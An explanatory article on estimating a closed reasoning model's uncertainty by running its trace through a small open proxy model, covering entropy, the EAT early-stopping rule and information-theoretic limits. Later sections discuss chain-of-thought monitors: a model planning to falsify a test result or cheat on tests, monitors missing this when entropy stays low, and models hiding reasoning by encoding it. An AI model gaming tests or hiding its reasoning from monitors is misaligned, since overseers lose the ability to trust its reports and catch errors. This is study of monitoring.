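# Monitoring a closed model's reasoning with a small open model

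## What an outsider can see of a closed reasoning model

A large language model is a neural network that continues text. Some companies publish the network's weights, the numbers set during training, so anyone with suitable hardware can run the model and inspect every quantity it computes. Other companies offer closed models, keeping the weights on their own servers and selling access through a programming interface that takes a prompt and returns text.

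People who rely on a closed model often want to know how certain an answer is, or whether the reasoning behind it has gone wrong. The most direct evidence is the probabilities the network computes at every step, which the interface may not return. One workaround is to run the closed model's text through a small open model and compute probabilities there. How well this works depends on what a language model computes and how much of that an outsider can see.

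### Tokens, logits and entropy

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Given some text, the model computes a score, called a logit, for every token that could come next. Logits can be any real numbers, so a function called softmax turns them into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the sum of them all. The textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) gives an example with a four-word vocabulary. After the words "So long and thanks for", the logits for *all*, *the*, *your* and *that* are 1.2, 0.9, 0.1 and −0.5, and softmax turns them into probabilities of 0.44, 0.33, 0.15 and 0.08.

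To write text, a program picks one token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the end of the text and runs the network again on the longer text. The operator can make the choice more or less random by dividing the logits by a number called the temperature before applying softmax. At a temperature of 0.5, the probability of *all* rises from 0.44 to 0.59. Because the choice is random, the same question can produce different answers on different runs, and someone who sees only the word *all* cannot tell whether its probability was 0.44 or 0.99.

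Entropy condenses a whole distribution into one number for how spread out it is. With probabilities $p_1, p_2, \dots$ for the possible next tokens, the entropy is

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \ln p_i$$

and its unit, when the logarithm is the natural one, is the nat. Two equally likely tokens give 0.693 nats. A 99-to-1 split between two tokens gives 0.056, and a single certain token gives zero. The four-word example comes to about 1.21, not far below the 1.39 that four equally likely words would give.

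Entropy depends only on the token probabilities, so a distribution with 99 percent on one token has the same entropy whether that token is right or wrong.

### Reasoning traces

A reasoning model is a language model that its developers have trained further to work through a problem in writing before it answers. This writing is called the reasoning trace. OpenAI released an early reasoning model, o1-preview, in September 2024. Wang, McInerney and colleagues (2025), in *EAT*, describe the usual layout as the question, a marker that opens the thinking, many lines of reasoning, a marker that closes the thinking, and then the answer. They say a typical trace is longer than 5,000 tokens, compared with a few hundred when a user prompts an ordinary model to think step by step.

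The markers are ordinary tokens. The network assigns the closing marker a probability at every step, and the reasoning normally ends when the program picks it. Anyone who controls the text can insert the marker early, and the model will then usually answer from the reasoning it has written so far. Researchers often use this to cut a trace at any point, sample an answer (a rollout), and see how the model would have replied if it had stopped there.

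### Four levels of access

The standard terms for access come from software testing. Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, distinguish black-box access, where an auditor sends inputs and studies outputs, from white-box access, where the auditor can also inspect weights and internal activations and retrain the model, with grey-box access in between. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, classify raw reasoning traces as black-box access and token probabilities and logits as grey-box. Research on model uncertainty mostly uses just two terms, black-box for text alone and white-box for anything that includes probabilities or activations, which is enough for monitoring.

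Monitoring requires distinguishing black-box access that includes the reasoning trace from access that includes only the final answer, because the answer alone gives a second model very little to read.

| Level of access | What the outsider receives | Signals it permits |
|---|---|---|
| Final answer only | The answer, and replies to follow-up questions | Confidence the model states in words; agreement among repeated answers |
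| Answer plus trace | The reasoning text as well | Also the content and length of the reasoning, changes of answer along the way, and any statistic a second model computes from the text |
| Token probabilities | Scores for the possible next tokens | Also the probability of the answer and the entropy at each token |
| Activations | The numbers inside the network's layers | Also probes, small classifiers that predict from those numbers whether, say, an answer is true |

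Token probabilities and activations take little computation to use once they are available. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026) reports that token-probability methods need only a single run of the model, and that probes need about the same amount of computation. The survey also cites evidence that activations contain information about reliability that never appears in the output, though most probes have to be trained on labelled examples. Charnock and colleagues point out that an evaluator with log-probabilities can directly estimate the distribution of a model's answers, without repeated sampling.

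Companies have a commercial reason to withhold log-probabilities. Charnock and colleagues warn that an outsider may be able to use them to work out details of a model's architecture, such as the width of its layers. Black-box access is typical of most current third-party evaluations, according to the glossary of *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026). A provider may also withhold the reasoning trace or alter it before release. If the provider releases the trace without the probabilities, an outsider has thousands of tokens of reasoning but can't see how much probability the model assigned to each one.

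### Asking the model, or sampling it again

The cheapest way to estimate a closed model's uncertainty is to ask the model how sure it is. But Lin and colleagues report that models tend to give high, rounded figures and to hedge less than people do, and the figure can shift with the wording of the request. The main alternative is to ask the same question several times and measure how far the answers agree. A refinement called semantic entropy groups the answers by meaning and computes a form of entropy over the groups, which requires only black-box access. Other methods examine the model's explanations, have several copies of a model debate, or combine several signals. Wang and Zhang (2026), in *A Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Large Language Models*, tested 24 methods on four models and four sets of questions. No method was best in every case, but combining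 signals worked well under most conditions.

Each additional sample from a reasoning model means paying for another complete trace. *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (Del, Kängsepp and colleagues, 2026) measured how much extra samples improve confidence estimates on three open reasoning models. It used AUROC, here the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer gets a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is guessing. On mathematics, one stated confidence scored 0.71, agreement among eight samples scored 0.79, and the average stated confidence over eight samples scored 0.81. Combining agreement with stated confidence reached 0.84 with only two samples, so taking many more looks like poor value. The cost is small for one question but large for a busy service. *Measuring Black-Box Confidence via Reasoning Trajectories* (2026) reports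 that ten samples from Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro cost about two cents per medical exam question at May 2026 prices. A four-sample system that added other signals cost about half that, and generating the reasoning accounted for 70 to 88 percent of its cost across the settings in the study.

Both remedies, in their usual form, also score an answer only after the model has finished. To find the line of the trace at which the answer became firm, an outsider would have to feed partial traces back to the closed model and sample answers from each. This requires an interface that accepts partial traces and a budget that covers the extra sampling.

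### A second model reads the trace

The proxy arrangement avoids sending anything back. The *target model* is the closed model under observation. The *proxy model* is an open model, usually much smaller, that runs on the outsider's own machine and computes the probabilities from the target's text.

Suppose the target is asked what remainder $7^{100}$ leaves on division by 13. The first half of its trace shows that $7^{12}$ leaves remainder 1 and that $100 = 8 \times 12 + 4$, so only $7^4$ matters. The outsider gives the proxy the question and this partial trace, adds the marker that closes the thinking and the words "Final answer:", and looks at the proxy's probabilities for the next token. If they are split evenly between 9 and 3, the entropy is 0.693. The next part of the trace shows that $7^2$ leaves 10, and that $10^2 = 100$ leaves 9. The outsider repeats the procedure with this part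 included, and the proxy now puts 99 percent on 9 and 1 percent on 3, which lowers the entropy to 0.056.

The figures are invented, but the procedure is from Wang and colleagues, who call the quantity EAT, for the entropy after the end-of-thinking marker. Each reading takes one pass of the proxy over the text, and the proxy writes no reasoning of its own. A model with 1.5 billion parameters can serve as the proxy on a single consumer graphics card. Wang and colleagues think the method could be useful even to a company that owns the target, since a very large model may run across many machines in a pipeline that engineers would rather not change.

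The idea of borrowing another model's probabilities predates reasoning traces. Geng, Cai and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Confidence Estimation and Calibration in Large Language Models*, already list "surrogate models" as a family of black-box methods, alongside stated confidence and agreement. They describe work in which Shrivastava and co-workers gave an open model such as Llama 2 the same task as the closed model and used the open model's probabilities in place of the missing ones. Geng and colleagues object that this assumes the two models are alike in ways that nobody had established. A trace weakens this objection, because the proxy in the example only has to follow an argument already on the page, not solve the problem unaided. But the result still measures the proxy's uncertainty about the answer given that text, not the target's own uncertainty.

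### Settled and wrong are different findings

A monitor of this kind might detect that the reasoning has *settled*, meaning that further thinking will not change the answer, so that the outsider can stop the model and save the remaining tokens. Or it might detect that something is *wrong* with the answer or the model's conduct.

In the remainder problem, the reasoning could settle on a wrong answer. Suppose the trace had miscounted 100 as eight twelves plus three. It would then have computed $7^3 = 343$ and arrived at a remainder of 5. A proxy that simply follows the text would put 99 percent on 5, and the entropy would again be 0.056. A proxy with better arithmetic might keep some probability on 9, the correct answer, and the higher entropy would then hint at the mistake. Experiments would be needed to find out how often that happens.

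Experiments on settling, error and misconduct need different standards to check results against. For settling, the standard is the target model's own later behaviour. Researchers cut a trace at many points, sample answers from each and note where the answers stop changing. Wang and colleagues sampled 128 answers after each line of reasoning and looked for the point where Pass@1, the share that were correct, levelled off. For error, the standard has to come from outside the model, from an answer key, a program that runs the code or a human judge. For misconduct, it has to be a set of cases that someone has labelled as misconduct.

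Results on one job can carry over to the other only to the extent that settled answers tend to be right. Wang and colleagues often found the two together, but they write that they do not know which part of a model's training produces the link. They also found that the link broke down on a set of graduate-level science questions. Where the model never reached the right answer, the entropy tended not to stabilise, and their stopping rule let the model run to the end of its token budget, which is at least a sign of trouble. Where accuracy fell as the reasoning went on, the entropy sometimes stabilised only after the best point to stop, so stable entropy accompanied a worse answer than the model would have given earlier.

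It is even harder to judge a model's conduct from the entropy of its next token. Charnock and colleagues count the detection of dangerous reasoning patterns among the benefits of seeing a trace, but that detection depends on the content of the text. A trace in which the model plans to falsify a test result can make the final answer as predictable as an honest trace does, and the entropy would be low in both cases.

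## What a second model's probabilities can show in theory

A proxy calculates its score from only the question, the visible text and its own weights, without access to the target's activations. This limits how much the score can reveal about the target. Any information in the score that the text lacks must come from the question or the proxy's weights.

### What the score can add to the text

The mutual information $I(X;Y)$ is the average drop in the entropy of $X$, or uncertainty about it, when someone learns $Y$. If $X$ is the toss of a fair coin, the mutual information is 0.693 nats when $Y$ is an accurate report of that toss and zero when $Y$ is the toss of a different coin. The conditional version $I(X;Y\mid Z)$ is the average drop for someone who already knows $Z$.

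Let $Q$ be the question, $T$ the target's visible text, $S$ the proxy's score and $M$ the target's internal state, meaning its activations and the probabilities it computes from them. The outsider does not know $M$, because the company keeps the weights and may also have given the target instructions that nobody else can see. But for a given question and text, the proxy returns the same score whatever $M$ is. Someone who has $Q$ and $T$ therefore learns nothing more about $M$ from $S$, so $I(M;S\mid Q,T)=0$. The chain rule for mutual information gives two ways to split what the text and the score together reveal about $M$:

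$$I(M;T\mid Q) + I(M;S\mid Q,T) = I(M;S\mid Q) + I(M;T\mid Q,S)$$

On the left only $I(M;T\mid Q)$ remains, and on the right neither term can be negative, so

$$I(M;S\mid Q) \le I(M;T\mid Q)$$

This is a case of the data-processing inequality. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) gives the general form, in which no function of some data can have more mutual information with another quantity than the data have. The same limit applies to a larger proxy or a cleverer statistic.

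The derivation treats the proxy's weights, $W$, as fixed and known. But nobody can read facts directly off billions of numbers, so for a real outsider the weights are a further source of information. Once the question and text are given, the score depends only on $W$, and a second use of the inequality gives, for any quantity $X$,

$$I(X;S\mid Q,T) \le I(X;W\mid Q,T)$$

Any information the score adds to the text must come from the second model's weights. If $X$ is whether the answer is right, the weights may add a lot, because training stores facts and skills in them. *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (Gorbett and Jana, 2026) gives the example of Llama-3-8B confidently answering that the United States entered the Second World War in 1942, when the correct year is 1941. A second model, Qwen2.5-7B, assigns the token "1942" a low probability when it processes the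 answer. Nothing about the string itself marks it as wrong, so the evidence comes from Qwen's training.

The weights help much less with $M$. Training fixed them before the target's run began, so they can hold only general knowledge of how such models behave. A perfect copy of the target would reproduce its state exactly if given everything the target had read. An ordinary proxy gives a less accurate estimate of that state, and no proxy can recover a hidden instruction that left no trace in the visible text.

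Mutual information also assumes a reader with unlimited computing power. Xu and colleagues point out that an encrypted message has as much mutual information with the sender's plans as the plain text does, because unlimited computation could decrypt it, but the message is useless to anyone who can't. They define usable information as the amount by which the data lower the best average prediction loss within a chosen family of predictors. Under this definition, processing can create usable information, so a proxy's score may give a person, or a simple threshold rule, more of it than thousands of tokens of raw reasoning. A small proxy may also fail to extract information that the target easily extracts from the same text.

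### Cross-entropy and the gap between two models

Let $p$ be the target's probabilities for the next token and $q$ the proxy's. An outsider who watches the target write can record how surprising each token is to the proxy, as $-\ln q$ of that token. Averaged over tokens drawn from $p$, this gives the cross-entropy, which splits into two parts:

$$H(p,q) = -\sum_i p_i \ln q_i = H(p) + D(p\,\|\,q), \qquad D(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_i p_i \ln\frac{p_i}{q_i}$$

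$H(p)$ is the target's entropy, and $D$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. If the target gives two tokens a probability of 0.5 each and the proxy gives them 0.9 and 0.1, the cross-entropy is 1.204, the sum of the target's entropy (0.693) and the divergence (0.511).

The outsider sees only the total, and 1.204 could also come from a very uncertain target that the proxy matches, or from a nearly certain target that the proxy misjudges. The proxy's own entropy, which EAT uses, is a different quantity. In this example it is 0.325, less than half the target's entropy.

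The outsider can't separate the target's entropy from the divergence, but fine-tuning can reduce the divergence. Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on new examples, in this case text that the target wrote. It lowers the proxy's average surprise at the target's tokens, which is an estimate of the cross-entropy. The target's entropy does not depend on the proxy's weights, so any real drop in the cross-entropy must come from a smaller divergence.

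*DALD* (Zeng, Tang and colleagues, 2024) fine-tunes a small open model on a closed model's output to better detect text the closed model wrote. Many detectors score a passage by its probabilities under the model suspected of writing it, and substitute an open "surrogate" when that model is closed. Zeng and colleagues found that a fixed surrogate mostly did worse as OpenAI released new versions of its models. They fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on 5,000 prompts and responses, which took less than ten minutes on four graphics cards. In distinguishing GPT-4's biomedical answers from human writing, AUROC rose from 0.80 to 0.98. The gain was smaller with GPT-Neo-2.7B as the surrogate and Claude 3 as the writer, from 0.89 to 0.90. A surrogate trained only on GPT-4's text also reached 0.98 on ChatGPT's biomedical answers and 0.99 on Claude 3's, so some of the benefit probably came from learning how chat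 models write in general rather than from matching one target.

Their appendix also bounds how far the two models' entropies can differ. Let $d$ be the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that the models give to any set of tokens. Pinsker's inequality says that $d \le \sqrt{D/2}$. With a vocabulary of $V$ tokens, the entropies can then differ by at most

$$d\ln(V-1) + h(d)$$

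where $h(d)$ is the entropy of a two-way split between $d$ and $1-d$. The guarantee is weak. With 32,000 tokens and a divergence of only 0.02, the entropies could still differ by 1.36 nats, about twice the entropy of a coin toss. Guaranteeing a difference below 0.1 would take a divergence of about 0.00007. Zeng and colleagues also assume that fine-tuning succeeds on almost every text, and admit to "taking quite a liberty" there. So the theory gives a reason to expect fine-tuning to help, but only experiments can show whether the entropies come close enough for monitoring.

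### The first token of a longer answer

Most answers are longer than one token. Xie, in *Lecture 3*, gives the chain rule for two variables, $H(X,Y) = H(X) + H(Y\mid X)$, and repeating it for an answer with tokens $A_1$ to $A_N$ gives

$$H(A_1,\dots,A_N) = H(A_1) + H(A_2\mid A_1) + \dots + H(A_N\mid A_1,\dots,A_{N-1})$$

where every term is also conditional on the question and the reasoning so far. As Wang and colleagues note, EAT is $H(A_1)$ alone. No term can be negative, so a high EAT guarantees a high entropy for the whole string. A low EAT guarantees nothing about the later tokens.

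Suppose the reasoning has left two answers, 113 and 127, equally likely, and the tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, splits numbers into digits. Both answers start with 1, so EAT, which measures only the first token's entropy, is zero. The second digit is 1 or 2 with equal probability, so it has an entropy of 0.693 nats. The third digit is certain once the second is known. If the tokenizer kept each number whole, EAT would be 0.693 nats.

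A partial fix is to let the proxy write out its most probable answer and take the geometric mean of the token probabilities. Wang and colleagues use this confidence score for comparison. For the answer 113, the score is $(1 \times 0.5 \times 1)^{1/3} = 0.79$. It now reflects the proxy's doubt about the second digit, but less strongly because the proxy is certain of the other two.

First-token entropy can also be too high. A model that is sure of the answer 9 might begin with "9" or with "The remainder is", and that choice of wording raises EAT. To avoid this, researchers add words such as "The final answer:" before taking the reading. Wang and colleagues found that two reasoning models from early 2025, with 1.5 billion and 8 billion parameters, needed the extra words for EAT to follow Pass@1, while two newer models did not. Their analysis does not establish whether a stable first token helps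 make the rest of the answer stable, but they suggest that the first token may sometimes act as a choice of overall plan.

### Three traces, two models

The remainder problem from the previous section shows how the two models' entropies can differ. Suppose 9, 3 and 5 are the only possible answers and 9 is correct. The table gives invented probabilities after three traces. The last column is the surprise, $-\ln$ of the probability each model assigns to the target's most likely answer, which is 9 for the first two traces and 5 for the third, which is wrong.

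| Trace | Model | 9 | 3 | 5 | Entropy | Surprise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conclusion stated | Target | 0.98 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.11 | 0.02 |
| | Proxy | 0.96 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.20 | 0.04 |
| Conclusion omitted | Target | 0.98 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.11 | 0.02 |
| | Proxy | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 1.09 | 0.92 |
| Wrong conclusion | Target | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.98 | 0.11 | 0.02 |
| | Proxy that follows the text | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.96 | 0.20 | 0.04 |
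| | Proxy that doubts the text | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.86 | 0.69 |
| | Proxy that is sure of 9 | 0.96 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.20 | 3.91 |

If the trace ends with "so the remainder is 9", the proxy only has to copy the conclusion, so both entropies are low even if the proxy is bad at arithmetic.

Now suppose the trace stops at the observation that only $7^4$ matters. A strong target may compute the remainder within its layers without writing it down, while a small proxy cannot. The target's entropy is 0.11 and the proxy's is 1.09. An outsider who waits for the proxy's entropy to fall will stop the target later than necessary, which wastes tokens but does not harm the answer. A worse error can occur when the trace omits the target's doubt. If the trace gives the remainder as 9 while the target still assigns 5 a substantial probability, the proxy's entropy will be low and the outsider may stop the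 target too soon.

When the miscount described earlier leads the trace to end at 5, the proxy that relies on the text is as confident as the target, while the proxy that gives the text less weight has a raised entropy of 0.86.

But a proxy that puts nearly all its probability on 9 has an entropy of only 0.20, the same as when it agrees with the target. Its surprise at the target's answer is 3.91, against 0.04 for the proxy that follows the text. Entropy doesn't depend on which answer the proxy favours, so it can miss complete disagreement. Gorbett and Jana's main measure, cross-model perplexity, therefore uses the surprise. It averages $-\ln q$ over the tokens of the target's answer and raises $e$ to that power. For these one-token answers it would be 50 for the proxy that favours 9 and 1.04 for the proxy that follows the text. Their companion measure, cross-model entropy, averages the proxy's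 entropy over the same tokens. Perplexity would be just as high if the target's answer were correct and the proxy were confidently wrong.

### Training a model to estimate the answer

None of the measures so far uses the correct answer. Ton, Taufiq and Liu (2024), in *Understanding Chain-of-Thought in LLMs through Information Theory*, supplied that information by training a separate "supervisor" model. It takes the reasoning up to step $j$, written $X_j$, and predicts the correct final answer $Y$. They define the information gain of a step as

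$$I(Y;X_j\mid X_{j-1}) = \mathbb{E}[\ln p(Y\mid X_j)] - \mathbb{E}[\ln p(Y\mid X_{j-1})]$$

and estimate it by how much the supervisor's average prediction loss falls when it receives that step. On a trace that drifts towards 5, the probability of the correct answer falls, so the gain for that trace is negative. The entropy may fall as well, which an entropy monitor would take for progress.

In one test, Llama-3-8B computed $3x$, then $2y$, then $3x+2y$ for whole numbers below 100,000. It got 80, 98 and 42 percent of these steps right, and the information gains were 0.67, 0.24 and 0.03, so the gain fell close to zero at the addition, where most of the errors were. The second experiment used solutions to mathematics problems in which human annotators had graded the steps. Correct steps had an average gain of 0.168 and incorrect ones 0.058. The method flagged 84 percent of the incorrect steps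 and 37 percent of the correct ones. A classifier that predicted whether the final answer would be right flagged 55 percent of the incorrect steps and 18 percent of the correct ones.

These results depend on several assumptions. Ton and colleagues suppose that a model can carry out only combinations of operations it learned in training, and that once a solution needs any other operation, neither that step nor any later one adds information about the correct answer. A systematic error would break the second assumption. If a model always counted one too few, a trained supervisor could learn to add one, and the faulty step would show a positive information gain.

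The formula also requires each $X_j$ to contain everything in the earlier steps, which holds if the supervisor reads the whole trace but not if it reads only the latest step or a summary. And it requires the supervisor's predictions to be close to the true probabilities. In theory the average gain cannot be negative, but it was −0.011 for steps that the annotators graded neutral.

The method's most serious limitation for monitoring is that it needs correct answers, both to train the supervisor and to score each trace. It can find where a model fails on questions with known answers, but it can't check a question whose answer is unknown. Wang and colleagues use an unmodified reasoning model as the proxy, which requires no training or answer key, but they have to count growing certainty about any answer as progress, even if it is wrong.

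### When the signal should transfer

The proxy's entropy can show whether the target's reasoning has settled as long as the two models' entropies level off at about the same time. Their values can differ. A constant gap of 0.3 nats, for example, would not affect a rule that waits for the entropy to stop changing, as EAT's does. In theory, the entropies should level off together when the target writes down its conclusions as it reaches them, the proxy can follow the steps in between, and the first answer token distinguishes the remaining candidate answers. A weak proxy should tend to lag, because its entropy falls only when the text states what the target has already computed. Fine-tuning on the target's traces should reduce the lag if the proxy has the capacity to learn the missing steps.

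To detect the target's errors, a proxy must make different mistakes from the target. It doesn't have to be the larger model, but it must more often have the right fact or skill in the cases where the target goes wrong. This requirement conflicts with using the proxy to measure the target's certainty. Training that reduced the divergence between the two models to zero would make the proxy ideal for measuring that certainty, but would also make it just as confident as the target in every one of the target's errors.

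To help a monitor detect misconduct, a trace must also carry information about the misconduct itself. *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* (Anwar, Bakker and colleagues, 2026) states this condition formally for a monitor that uses a trace to predict some property of the output, such as whether a program cheats on its tests. Even an ideal monitor gains at most $\sqrt{2I}$ in accuracy over seeing the prompt alone, where $I$ is the mutual information between the trace and that property, given the prompt. If the trace carries 0.02 nats about cheating, the gain is at most 20 percentage points. A trace may carry a great deal of information about which program the model will write and none about whether that program cheats.

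In this analysis, real monitors fall short of the ideal for two reasons. The "information gap" is the average divergence between the target's outputs and those the monitor predicts, the same kind of divergence that fine-tuning reduces. The "elicitation error" is the monitor's failure to detect misconduct even when the output is known. Anwar and colleagues expect elicitation error to be the larger of the two with current models, which have little ability to hide their reasoning by encoding it. A proxy's entropy doesn't measure whether the target is misbehaving, so the elicitation error would remain even if the proxy matched the target perfectly.

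## Controlled tests of stopping recorded reasoning with a proxy's entropy

In theory, a proxy can show when reasoning has settled even if its entropy differs from the target's, provided the two entropies level off at about the same time. Wang and colleagues tested this in the EAT paper, published in September 2025 and revised in April 2026. Most of their targets were open models, so they could sample a target's answers at every stage of its reasoning and compare them with the entropy.

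They aimed to reduce overthinking, in which a model keeps reasoning after it could already have given its best answer. In one example, they asked an 8-billion-parameter model for the first seven digits of pi. The correct answer appears in the first paragraph of the trace, but the model rechecks and restates it for more than ten further paragraphs.

### The stopping rule

Let $\mathrm{EAT}_n$ be the proxy's next-token entropy after the question, the first $n$ paragraphs of the trace, the end-of-thinking marker, a line break and usually the words "Final answer:". The marker is essential, because when Wang and colleagues measured the entropy at paragraph breaks without it, with the same compute, they found little relation to Pass@1. They suspect that entropy without the marker depends on where the model is within a step, such as whether it is about to start another round of checking.

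Single readings jump about, so the stopping rule uses a moving variance. It has two settings, a weight $\alpha$ between 0 and 1 and a threshold $\delta$, and it repeats five steps:

1. Let the target write up to the next paragraph break.
2. Compute the new reading, $x_n = \mathrm{EAT}_n$, with the proxy.
3. Update the moving mean: $m_n = (1-\alpha)\,m_{n-1} + \alpha x_n$.
4. Update the moving variance: $v_n = (1-\alpha)\,v_{n-1} + \alpha (x_n - m_n)^2$.
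5. If at least $4/\alpha$ checks have passed and $v_n$ is below $\delta$, close the reasoning and let the target answer. Otherwise go back to step 1.

The loop also ends if the target closes its own reasoning or reaches a token limit. The weight $\alpha$ sets how quickly old readings lose influence. At $\alpha = 0.2$, the averages reflect roughly the last five readings.

Both averages start at zero, so their early values are misleading. At $\alpha = 0.2$, a first reading of 1.2 produces a mean of only 0.24 and a large, spurious variance. The warm-up condition in step 5 therefore prevents any stop before check 20.

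### A worked example

In a hypothetical example with $\alpha = 0.2$ and $\delta = 0.001$, the target is working on the remainder problem. For 24 paragraphs it tries one approach after another, and the proxy's entropy alternates between 1.2 and 0.2. In paragraph 25 the target states that the remainder is 9. From then on, the proxy assigns 9 a probability of 99 percent, and every entropy reading is 0.056.

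| Check | Reading | Moving mean | Moving variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.2 | 0.240 | 0.184 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 0.232 | 0.148 |
| 20 | 0.2 | 0.637 | 0.199 |
| 24 | 0.2 | 0.641 | 0.198 |
| 25 | 0.056 | 0.524 | 0.202 |
| 30 | 0.056 | 0.209 | 0.105 |
| 40 | 0.056 | 0.072 | 0.013 |
| 51 | 0.056 | 0.057 | 0.0011 |
| 52 | 0.056 | 0.057 | 0.0009 |

The rule stops the target at check 52, 27 paragraphs after the conclusion first appeared. At check 25 the variance rises slightly because the entropy suddenly drops far below its mean.

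Most of this delay is built into the formula. Step 4 keeps four fifths of the old variance and adds a term that cannot be negative, so the variance can shrink by at most a fifth per check. Falling from 0.3 to 0.001, a factor of 300, therefore takes at least $\ln 300 / \ln 1.25 = 25.6$ checks, which rounds up to 26. The minimum drops to 12 checks at $\alpha = 0.4$ and rises to 55 at $\alpha = 0.1$.

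The delay in tokens depends on how often the proxy takes a reading. Wang and colleagues' plots imply an average of roughly 40 tokens per paragraph on long mathematics traces, so 26 checks, one per paragraph, would span about 1,000 tokens. That delay is modest on a trace of 10,000 tokens, but on a trace of 1,500 it leaves almost nothing to save.

The formula also measures only how steady the entropy is, not how low. If the proxy gave two answers equal probability after every paragraph, each reading would be 0.693, and the variance would drop below 0.001 at check 27. The rule would then stop the target even though its text hadn't settled the question. The formula doesn't prevent this kind of false stop, but it may be uncommon, because Wang and colleagues found that entropy on unsolved questions is usually both high and noisy.

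### Gaps between the two models' entropies

Using the variance helps when the readings come from a proxy, because a constant gap between the proxy's entropy and the target's soon has little effect on it. Suppose the proxy's entropy is always 0.3 nats above the target's. The moving mean rises by nearly the same amount, so the difference $x_n - m_n$ changes by only $0.3 \times 0.8^n$, which is about 0.003 nats at check 20 and keeps shrinking. In the worked example, adding 0.3 nats to every reading leaves the stop at check 52.

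The scale of the proxy's entropy affects when the rule stops. If every reading from the proxy is twice the target's, the variance is four times as large, and the rule stops at check 58 instead of 52. With readings half the target's, it stops at check 46. These shifts hardly matter, but a larger scale can also prevent the rule from triggering at all, because real readings never become perfectly constant. Suppose the target's entropy keeps fluctuating after the answer has settled, with a variance of 0.0005. The rule works on the target's own entropy, because 0.0005 is below $\delta$. On a proxy with readings twice as large, the variance stays near 0.002, which is too high for the rule to trigger. Multiplying $\delta$ by four would fix this, but an outsider who cannot see the target's entropy has no direct way to find the right factor and has to set $\delta$ by trial.

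*Calibration-Free Early Stopping for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via E-processes* (2026), a later paper, uses the same entropy but doesn't take its variance. It divides the entropy by ln 10, the entropy of ten equally likely answers, and smooths the result. The smoothed value can distinguish a steady low entropy from a steady high one, but with a proxy, a constant difference between the two models' entropies would shift it permanently.

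Choosing $\delta$ is hard even without a proxy. *Early Stopping for Large Reasoning Models via Confidence Dynamics* (2026) ran EAT as a baseline, tried four values of $\delta$ on 20 AIME questions and got the best performance from $10^{-5}$, a hundredth of the value in the worked example. At $\alpha = 0.2$, the stricter threshold adds at least 21 checks to the delay. *Conformal Thinking* (Wang, Suresh and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by some of EAT's creators, concedes that a threshold can be harder to set than a token budget. A budget of 5,000 tokens has an obvious meaning, whereas the threshold for a given error rate varies widely between signals.

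### Recording once and replaying

Wang and colleagues used DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, Qwen3-4B-Thinking-2507 and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B as targets. They computed EAT mainly with the 8B model and the much smaller DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, so when the 8B model was the target, it could also supply its own entropy.

The questions came from three benchmarks. MATH-500 has 500 competition mathematics problems, and AIME 2025 is the 2025 American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a harder contest for school students. GPQA-Diamond has 198 graduate-level science questions, which the researchers used both with and without the multiple-choice options. Software checked whether the mathematical answers were equivalent to the reference answers, and another language model, GPT-4o-mini, judged the open-ended science answers.

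For each question, they generated and saved one long trace. After each paragraph of the trace, they computed EAT and measured Pass@1 from 128 sampled answers. They could then simulate any stopping rule by finding where it would have cut the trace and looking up the accuracy there. This simulation is fair because a stopping rule does not affect the text before the stop. They tried 40 values of $\delta$ and 40 fixed budgets from 250 to 10,000 tokens on the same traces, without running the target again.

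With 128 samples, the standard error of Pass@1 at any one point is at most 4.4 percentage points. This doesn't include variation between traces. The target would write a different trace on another run, but the researchers recorded only one per question because of the cost. Much of that variation averages out over 500 questions, but the AIME test with the 4B target had only 15, so a single question can move the average by up to 6.7 points.

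### Savings by target and proxy

Each value of $\delta$ gives a total token count and an average accuracy. Plotting these pairs for all values of $\delta$ produces one curve, and the fixed budgets produce another. On MATH-500 and AIME 2025, EAT reduced token use by 12 to 22 percent without lowering accuracy.

The gain comes from stopping at a different point for each question. Suppose the answers to 100 questions settle at various points between 1,000 and 7,000 tokens, averaging 4,000. A fixed budget has to be 7,000 tokens per question to let every answer settle, which uses up to 700,000 tokens in total. A rule that stops each trace 1,000 tokens after its answer settles uses 500,000.

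With the 8B model as the target, stopping based on either its own entropy or the 1.5B proxy's used tokens more efficiently than fixed budgets. The 1.5B proxy also worked on the 70B Llama model, which has about 47 times as many parameters, but the savings were smaller. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the Llama model writing shorter traces and overthinking less, which leaves less to cut. With the 4B model as the target, stopping based on its own entropy, the 1.5B model's or the 8B model's was also more token-efficient than fixed budgets on mathematics.

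A proxy much weaker than the target can follow mathematical reasoning well enough to be useful. One reason may be that these traces often state their conclusions. One trace that the researchers annotated by hand gives the answer $1+2i$ on at least seven lines between line 16 and line 174. The proxy's entropy rose and fell when measured at every line, but declined much more smoothly when measured only at the lines with an answer. This fits the theoretical case in which the proxy mainly has to copy a conclusion.

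These curves show what the best threshold could have achieved on questions whose results the researchers already had. An operator has to choose $\delta$ before seeing the results, and may choose a worse value. The curves also do not measure how closely the proxy's entropy follows the target's own.

### Confidence scores and repeated answers

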